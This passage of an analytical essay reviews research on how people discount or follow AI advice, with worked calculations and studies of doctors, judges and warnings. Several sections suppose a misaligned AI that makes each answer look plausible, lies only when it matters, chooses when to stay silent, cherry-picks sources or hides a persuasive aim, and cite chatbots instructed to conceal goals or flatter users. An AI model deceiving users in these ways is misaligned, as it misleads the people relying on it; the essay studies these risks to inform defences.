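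These results fit only part of the Trojan Horse hypothesis. If fluent AI persuades people by seeming competent and kind, a chatbot that has just given terrible advice should lose influence, and it didn't. But the results fit the hypothesis's other idea, that people accept advice unless something in it looks wrong. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide separately for each reply whether to defer, using a rule like "this advice seems good enough".

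That rule gives some protection against an AI that makes obvious mistakes, but very little against one that is trying to mislead. A manipulative AI has an incentive to make each reply look sensible, and people who judge replies one at a time will not notice that its advice always favors the same product. Good reasons also seem to matter less here than in the political experiments, where the number of factual claims predicted persuasion. This may be because a dilemma about whether to help a friend offers few facts to cite.

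People may become harder to fool with practice. The Trojan Horse paper says that vigilance is partly learned and that people came to distrust advertising over the twentieth century. But people could learn to recognize advertisements because they look different from other information and advertisers have an obvious motive. A chatbot that misleads users on one question in a hundred looks the same as a helpful one on the other 99.

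## What does discounting cost when the AI is right?

If a chatbot misleads its users on one question in a hundred, discounting its advice makes their answers less accurate on the other 99. The loss depends on how much more the AI knows than they do. People lose little by underweighting advice from someone who knows as much as they do, which is why Yaniv's students did almost as well as they could have. But when the AI is much more accurate than they are, the usual discount eliminates most of the possible benefit.

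### A worked example

Suppose a homeowner is estimating how many days a renovation will take. Her typical error is 20 days, the AI's is 5, and their errors are independent. (The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error.) By the variance formula, the AI's estimate deserves a weight of 400/425, or 0.94, which would leave her with a typical error of 4.9 days. If she gives it 0.37, the average weight for a neutral adviser, her typical error is

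√(0.63² × 400 + 0.37² × 25) = 12.7 days

She does better than she would without the advice, but her error is more than two and a half times the lowest she could achieve. If she gave the advice a weight of 0.45, about the average for advice labeled as coming from a machine, her error would be 11.2 days.

The table repeats the calculation for better and worse AIs.

| AI's typical error | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 0.37 |
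|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0.50 | 14.1 days | 14.6 days |
| 10 days | 0.80 | 8.9 days | 13.1 days |
| 5 days | 0.94 | 4.9 days | 12.7 days |
| 2 days | 0.99 | 2.0 days | 12.6 days |

When the AI is as fallible as the homeowner, discounting its advice adds half a day to her error. As the AI improves from the first row to the last, the lowest error she could achieve falls by 12 days, but her actual error falls by only 2. Even a perfect AI couldn't bring her actual error below 12.6 days, because 63% of her own mistake always remains.

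Assuming that her errors are independent of the AI's probably overstates how much her own estimate adds. If they tend to make the same mistakes, her estimate adds less, and once their errors have a correlation of 0.25, it adds nothing and she should adopt the AI's answer. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives similar conditions under which a person and a model can do better together than either alone, and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on real forecasting questions.

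### How much misalignment would justify the discount?

A weight of 0.37 would be right if the AI's answers were, on average, much worse than they look. Suppose that a share p of them are misaligned and that these have a typical error of B days. The AI's overall error variance is then

(1 − p) × 25 + p × B²

For 0.37 to be the best weight, this must equal 400 × 0.63/0.37, or 681. The last column below gives the value of p at which it does. The middle column shows how common misaligned answers must be to meet a weaker condition, that a weight of 0.37 does better than 0.94, the best weight for an honest AI.

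| Typical error of misaligned answers | 0.37 does better than 0.94 if p is above | 0.37 is the best weight if p is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 2% | 7% |
| 40 days | 12% | 42% |
| 30 days | 21% | 75% |

If misaligned answers are wildly wrong, a small share of them is enough to justify a heavy discount, but the homeowner could also spot them most easily. Honest advice would typically be about 21 days from her own estimate and very rarely more than 60, so advice 100 days away should make her suspicious. She could reject such answers and still accept the rest. Answers that are off by 40 days are harder to notice, but they would justify the usual discount only if she believed that about two in five answers were misaligned.

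The calculation holds B fixed, so it fails if the AI exaggerates to offset the discount. Discounting would then weaken only the honest answers. The calculation also treats every question as equally important. If an AI is honest about renovations and lies only about pensions, its average record is a poor guide to how much weight its pension advice deserves.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

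*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest record of actual losses up to mid-2023. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

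One study in their collection shows both results. People sorted fake hotel reviews from real ones and identified birds in photographs, with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In the hotel review task, people got most of the benefit of the AI's advice but would have done better by copying all of its answers.

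Comparing the results of people using an AI with those of the AI alone separates the harm from discounting its advice from the harm from following its errors. Someone who copies an AI's mistakes does no worse than the AI, which made the same mistakes. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision, so if people did worse than the AI, they overruled it when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. The −0.54 is therefore fairly close to a measure of the harm from discounting. Following errors matters in the comparison with people alone, because it can lead them to give up answers they would have gotten right.

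Most of these experiments predate today's AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues warn in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that many used simple classifiers and that the results may not apply to current systems. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an update restricted to generative AI, found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. It pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The earlier shortfall was 0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to show that it has grown. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so individual figures may contain errors.

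### Doctors who kept their own wrong answers

Two 2026 experiments recorded doctors' answers before and after they saw an AI's, which makes it possible to count each kind of loss.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, difficult written cases to diagnose. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors without AI were right 37% of the time, and doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions were right 58% of the time. GPT-5 alone was right 77% of the time. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI that cited its sources. Their accuracy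 rose from 71% to 83%. The paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right on 87.5% of the same questions.

| | Kidney cases | Skin questions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, AI right | 178 | 171 |
| Of these, doctor stayed wrong | 93 | 61 |
| Doctor right at first, then wrong after incorrect AI advice | 1 | 17 |

In both experiments, doctors lost far more by rejecting correct advice than by following errors. The contrast is greatest for the kidney cases, where only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong. That result is only weak evidence of how well doctors resist bad advice, because the paper doesn't report how many of the doctors who gave those answers saw an incorrect suggestion.

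The dermatologists' resistance did protect some of their correct answers. Of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 31. If they had always followed the AI, they would have lost those 31 answers and gained the 61 they missed. If they had followed it whenever it was right and never when it was wrong, they would have reached 94% accuracy, above both their own and the AI's.

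Participants used the AI's citations to decide when to accept its answer, but this was unreliable. They adopted 77% of its useful corrections when they thought at least one citation supported its answer, compared with 34% otherwise. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer only 35% of the time if a citation seemed to support the AI, compared with 92% if none did.

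How much doctors lose by rejecting good advice, compared with following bad advice, depends on how often the AI is wrong. When researchers plant errors in a large share of cases, as in the mammogram experiment, much more of the loss comes from following bad advice. When an AI is right nearly 90% of the time, doctors have many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

Other trials also find that doctors do somewhat worse than the AI they consult. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of 70 clinicians by Everett and colleagues, the clinician and a custom GPT system each made a diagnosis, and the system then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between it and the clinicians who used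 it was not statistically significant. The gap was much larger in the 2024 trial of 50 US physicians, where access to a model barely helped. The summary of disagreements may partly explain why clinicians came closer to the AI's score in the Everett trial.

Some experiments report large gains from AI advice but don't compare the results with those of the AI alone. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Doctors who discount an AI can still learn a lot from it.

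Rejecting good advice also takes time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the expert, and that experts spend significant time on these contradictions. A doctor who thinks hard about a correct suggestion and then rejects it has spent that time and gained nothing. Even useful advice can take time. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians in a 2025 trial made better decisions about patient care with GPT-4 but took longer over them.

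### Why a better AI did not help radiologists

People make other mistakes with good advice besides underweighting it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

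The radiologists did respond to the AI, and their estimates moved about 18% closer to its own on average. Yet they became no more accurate. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to estimates that the same radiologists made with and without the AI:

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (radiologist's own log-odds)

On the log-odds scale, independent pieces of evidence add up, so a radiologist who used them correctly would give both terms a weight of 1. Suppose she starts at 50% and the AI's evidence should take her to 90%. With a weight of 0.26, she goes only to 64%. (This is not the same measure as the weight of advice, so the 0.26 shouldn't be compared directly with 0.37.)

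Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting of this kind, on its own, never makes a decision worse than it would be without AI. The radiologist moves in the right direction but stops too soon. The harm came from double counting. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, but radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a faint shadow leads the radiologist to put the chance at 50% and the AI to put it at 30%. Because the AI is more accurate and its estimate is based on the same shadow, she should probably lower hers. But 30% is well above 10%, so if she treats it as separate evidence of disease, she raises her estimate to 59% in the model.

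The AI's help produced no average gain because it made estimates more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when the AI was unsure, and the two effects canceled out. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point in theory, showing that extra information can hurt someone who misjudges how much the AI's information overlaps with her own, though it can't hurt a perfectly rational person. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

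The AI in these experiments was an image classifier published in 2019, and the correct answers were the combined opinions of five experienced radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. A language model that explains its reasoning might make the overlap easier to see.

People may also combine evidence differently in other tasks. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI said whether that was more likely than not. They changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they were almost sure of, whereas the kind of model that Agarwal and colleagues used predicts larger changes when people are unsure. If the AI is right, its advice helps most when people are confidently wrong, so this pattern would limit the accuracy lost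 through discounting. It would also make people easier to mislead when they are confident and correct.

### When professionals override algorithms

Outside experiments, professionals can often overrule an algorithm, and some have done so for years. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large US city. An algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge can follow or override the recommendation.

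Angelova and colleagues compared each bail judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges wouldn't seem less accurate just because they released more people. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they compared the results with those of releasing the 80% whom the algorithm considered least risky. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from similar defendants whom other judges had released, relying on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

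The bail judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. Judges also get little feedback on their mistakes, because a defendant they wrongly detain has no chance to show that release would have been safe.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar evidence from other fields. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations hired worse employees. Abaluck and colleagues found in 2021 that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. People may also choose badly which recommendations to override. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele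 and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

Some overrides were right, though. The remaining 10% of bail judges did better than the algorithm, apparently by using information it didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also knew things the algorithm didn't, but they misjudged which of them mattered. For example, they became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

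The radiologists also had useful knowledge of their own. Among patients to whom the AI gave similar probabilities, the radiologists gave higher probabilities to those who had the condition. They could also see clinical history that the AI couldn't, such as lab results and the treating doctor's notes, which brought their estimates about 4% closer to the correct answers. A radiologist who overrules the AI because of a lab result has a good reason, but egocentric discounting gives her own opinion extra weight whether or not she has such a reason.

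### The cost as AI improves

Overriding an AI becomes harder to justify as it gets more accurate. Suppose a person answers two-choice questions and is right 60% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's. The table shows how they would disagree over 100 questions, and her accuracy if she deferred to the AI in half of those disagreements without being able to tell who was right.

| AI's accuracy | AI right, person wrong | AI wrong, person right | Person's final accuracy |
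|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28 | 18 | 65% |
| 90% | 36 | 6 | 75% |
| 99% | 39.6 | 0.6 | 79.5% |

Her accuracy keeps rising, but her gap with the AI grows from 5 points in the first row to almost 20 in the last. To do better than the 90% AI, she would have to be more than six times as likely to reject its advice when it is wrong as when it is right. For the 99% AI, the figure is 66 times. By the same reasoning, the dermatologists had to be about 3.6 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice to match their AI, but they were 1.8 times as likely.

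*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of how well people distinguish good advice from bad. Readily accepting an AI's advice can help even a person who distinguishes poorly if the AI is more accurate than they are, but it can hurt when the person is more accurate.

A sensible discount can also go out of date quickly. In late 2023, experts scored 65% on a test of graduate-level science questions and the best model scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues recount that models passed the experts within about a year. Someone who learned in 2023 to trust her own answers over a chatbot's, and kept doing so, would soon have been overruling a more accurate source.

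*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes an August 2026 *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, who argue that doctors should sometimes leave a task to AI. Once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, they write, having a physician correct it is likely to make care worse. They cite chess, where computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers by 2017. According to epocrates, they make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. They acknowledge that most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four have financial interests in AI companies.

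The AIs in all these comparisons made unintentional mistakes, and nobody had given them a reason to mislead. A hospital that let an AI decide alone would avoid the errors doctors make by discounting good advice, but the doctors could no longer stop the AI if it was pursuing a different goal from the hospital's. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) consider it reasonable to ask only whether people do better with an AI than without it, if the AI does not share human values or if law or safety rules out full automation. By that standard, people who discount good AI advice usually still benefit from it.

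## What helps people reject bad AI advice and keep the good?

Most remedies that researchers have tested change how often people follow an AI but don't make them much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Telling people a chatbot's aim can halve its influence on their political opinions, but only if somebody knows the aim and reveals it. Giving people feedback on results, or advice they can check, seems more likely to improve their judgment, though the evidence for both is thin.

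### Why the average weight of advice is the wrong target

The goal is selective reliance: following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The average weight of advice can't measure this because it combines responses to good and bad advice. Suppose an AI contradicts each of three people 100 times and is right 80 times and wrong 20 times.

| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
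|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 20 | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Carla | 48 | 32 | 2 | 18 |

Ben follows half as many wrong answers as Ann, but also half as many right ones, so he is more reluctant than Ann without being any better at spotting errors. Carla follows exactly as much advice as Ann, yet she accepts fewer wrong answers than Ben. If an experiment reported only how much advice each person followed on average, Ben would look like the safest of the three, and Ann and Carla would look the same.

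*Beyond AI advice* uses signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing yes-or-no judgments, to measure the two qualities separately. If H is the share of right advice that a person follows and F is the share of wrong advice, then

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Ann and Ben both score 0 for discrimination, and Carla scores about 1.5. Real people are closer to Ben. Across ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, people whose first answer differed from the AI's adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. These rates give a discrimination score of only about 0.4 and a reluctance score of about 0.6.

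### Explanations and richer displays

If people could see how an AI reached its answer, they might notice when it had gone wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, some saw a written explanation, and some saw both.

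| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77% | 65% | 67% |

Accuracy rose by 5 percentage points between the first row and the last because people followed the AI more often and the AI was usually right. Their discrimination score hardly changed, from 0.31 to 0.38. (These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 0.4, because people gave no first answer, so "following" includes cases where they would have agreed with the AI anyway.) If the AI had been wrong 75% of the time and people had responded in the same way, the fullest display would have cut their accuracy from 50% to 46%.

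Showing the separate verdicts made a difference only when the two matched. For cars where they did, showing both increased how often people followed right advice from 71% to 80%, and wrong advice from 63% to 75%. But matching verdicts were no more likely to be right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts came from the same language model. A misleading AI could exploit people's trust in agreement by offering several assessments that all support its recommendation.

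Some features of an explanation may help people tell good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies. These cues are useful against honest mistakes, but an AI that was trying to mislead people would have every reason to keep its explanations consistent and choose its sources carefully.

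The same review reports a test of three other measures with 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. The researchers added a permanent disclaimer, highlighted the uncertain words in the AI's answer, or had the AI imply its answer without stating it. According to the review, warnings changed people's awareness more readily than their behavior, and making advice harder to use could change how much people relied on it overall without helping them tell good advice from bad.

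### Feedback on results

People might learn when to trust an AI if they found out afterward whether it had been right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis of people working with AI. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

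In the conditions without feedback, people with AI fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by an average of 0.17 standard deviations. With feedback, they came out ahead by 0.12. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is tentative. The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its answers:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
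|---|---|---|
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when feedback on outcomes lets people learn how reliable the AI is. Feedback made no detectable difference when the AI gave no explanations. But the +0.30 estimate comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. None of the 74 papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the papers that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

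Feedback protects people from an adviser that means to mislead them only if it arrives before the harm is done and the adviser lies often enough to damage its record. Jones and colleagues' experiments showed that feedback can even help such an adviser if the adviser is honest until the question that matters.

### Advice that people can check

A person who can check an answer directly doesn't need to know how reliable the adviser is. Fok and Weld, cited by Mishra and colleagues, argue that an explanation is useful mainly when it lets people verify the answer. The explanations in the used-car experiment described how the AI reached its verdict but gave buyers no new evidence about the car.

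The bat-and-ball puzzle shows how easy it can be to check advice. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer, that the ball costs 10 cents, must be wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. This check takes a few seconds and works however confident or well-meaning the adviser seems. But it helps only people who make it, and Shaw and Nave's participants usually accepted the chatbot's wrong answers to such puzzles.

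In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the evidence behind an AI's advice trusted the AI less (r = −0.29), while those who made more use of its explanations trusted it slightly more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to use the evidence.

Checking is the remedy that depends least on the adviser's honesty, provided the means of checking are independent of the AI, such as a calculation or an official price list. A list of sources the AI selected is a much weaker check, because every source can be genuine and the selection still one-sided. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment usually gave up their correct answers when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Many important questions have no quick check. Nobody can verify today which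 pension fund will do best over 30 years, although a saver can check what each fund charges.

### Systems that decline to answer

An AI could also leave out the advice it is least sure of. If it judged its own uncertainty well, its remaining advice would be better on average, and people could safely follow more of it. This works only if people remain willing to listen to the AI.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. Each had four or five options, two of them good. The AI advised one group on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input would be beneficial, and it stayed silent on two of the middle decisions, chosen at random so that the silences carried no information. On the last two decisions, the AI gave both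 groups sound advice to change their answer.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financially expert | 38% accepted | 53% accepted |
| Everyone else | 73% accepted | 68% accepted |

The self-rated experts, about a quarter of the sample, became more receptive, while the small drop among everyone else could be due to chance. Withholding some advice seems to have prevented a decline among the experts. When their first answer was poor, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while acceptance rose from 61% to 67% among those whose AI sometimes withheld it. The latter group also reported less mental effort, which Wolczynski and colleagues think explains part of the effect. Self-rated expertise predicted who would respond this way, but actual accuracy did not.

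The experiment shows that an AI's silence on some questions can help confident people make better use of its good advice. Because the AI's advice was always sound, the experiment didn't test whether silence helps anyone reject bad advice. Silence offers no protection against a misaligned AI that chooses when to stay silent. Such an AI could decline harmless questions to seem modest, then answer the one that matters to its goals.

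### Warnings and disclosed motives

Disclosure is a common remedy for human advisers' conflicts of interest, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that it can backfire. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes the experiment, in which advisers estimated the value of a jar of coins for judges, who earned more for accurate guesses. Judges did not discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the bias. Disclosure also led advisers to exaggerate more, partly to offset the discount they expected and partly because they felt that disclosing the conflict made exaggeration acceptable. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both reasons in further experiments.

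Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can even make people more likely to comply. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments in which people who learned of a conflict trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) found that people also felt pressure because they worried that refusing would look like an accusation. People may care less about offending a chatbot, so these effects may be weaker with AI.

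Four sets of experiments from 2026 tested warnings about AI directly:

| Task | What people learned | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing a policy | That they were talking to an AI | None (opinions moved 13.1 points, against 12.6 with no label) |
| Discussing a policy | The chatbot's aim and its instructions | Halved (6.3 points) |
| Discussing politics | That AI can have motives and may be one-sided | Cut by 48% |
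| Choosing an e-book | Which books the chatbot was promoting | No significant change (56% chose a promoted book, against 61%) |
| Discussing a personal conflict | That the chatbot may agree even when they are wrong | No reliable change |

The first two rows come from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK. The label identifying the chatbot as AI made no difference because 98% to 99% of people already knew. The more effective notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal. This test was unusually favorable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. The chatbot also had no information about which notice people had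 seen, so it couldn't exaggerate to compensate, as the human advisers did.

A vaguer warning can also work. In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, such a warning reduced persuasion by about half across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In one experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. A general warning is therefore more useful against a misaligned AI, because the developer may not know the AI's real aim and so couldn't describe it accurately in a specific warning.

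The e-book experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) may have given people too little reason to resist the chatbot's recommendations. The researchers chose the promoted books at random, so these were no worse on average than the others, and a reader who accepted a recommendation lost little. The result is still worrying, because people who used an ordinary search engine chose a promoted book only 22% of the time. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share of people choosing a promoted book fell to 41%, but people almost never identified which books it had favored.

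The personal conflicts were different because the chatbot told people what they probably wanted to hear. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. A warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but it didn't reliably make them less sure they were in the right or more willing to make amends. So asking people whether they trust an AI is a poor way to tell whether a warning has protected them.

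None of these experiments shows that warnings make people more selective, because every chatbot in them was trying to influence the user. A warning that halves the effect of all AI advice would make Ann act like Ben. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI, which is mildly encouraging, but they left the effect on accurate advice to future research. In Jaquiery's experiments, a warning made people give less weight even to advice they believed was honest.

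### Second opinions

A second opinion can reveal that an adviser is wrong, but it may also lead people to reject good advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had people judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. In two experiments with 944 people in total, those who always saw a second opinion followed less of the AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice. In the first experiment, their accuracy did not change significantly. It made no difference whether people were told the second opinion came from a person or another AI.

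In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who did followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. This is a hopeful sign that people can rely on AI selectively, although those who chose to ask may differ from those who didn't.

*Beyond AI advice* proposes a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's answer before deciding. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The researchers calculated the procedure's results on their ten datasets, using answers that people had already given without AI. In all ten, it would have been more accurate than giving people AI advice, by an average of about 4 percentage points. It would have needed the second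 person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The procedure wastes less good advice, but it is worse at stopping bad advice. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people adopted such advice when they saw it. But people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person overruled the AI only 47% of the time, whereas people who received its advice rejected it 80% of the time.

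Compared with ordinary advice, the procedure raised accuracy on average by 10.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. By these averages, the procedure is the better choice as long as the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. A deceptive AI could only cast a vote, so it couldn't argue, flatter or exaggerate. It could still do harm by voting for the wrong answer when people are likely to make the same mistake.

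A second opinion helps against a misaligned AI only if it is independent. Another conversation with the same chatbot isn't independent, and a different product built on the same model may not be either. As the used-car buyers showed, people are easily reassured when two answers from one source agree.

### Limits set in advance

A person who can't tell when an AI is lying or what its motives are can still limit the harm a lie could do. The trust region limits that harm for the reports a judge accepts, and a simpler version would limit the decision itself. For example, before opening a chatbot, a saver might decide to move no more than 10% of her pension on its advice without first talking to a human adviser.

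The case for such limits comes from theory, mainly Dworczak and Smolin's model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence on whether people would accept them. In its experiment, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Some had to choose between using a model's predictions unchanged and ignoring the model. Others could use the model and adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. People were more willing to use the model when they could make these limited adjustments, but showing them how it worked had no significant effect. The experiment's limit kept people close to the model's predictions, whereas protection against a misaligned AI requires a limit that keeps the decision close to what the person would have done without the AI.

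Such a limit keeps the saver from getting the full benefit when the AI is right to recommend a large change. It also has to cover the total effect of the advice, or an AI could move her whole pension 10% at a time. And she has to keep to it while talking to a system that may be very good at arguing for an exception. A bank or hospital can enforce a limit more easily than a person alone, by requiring a second signature for any larger change.
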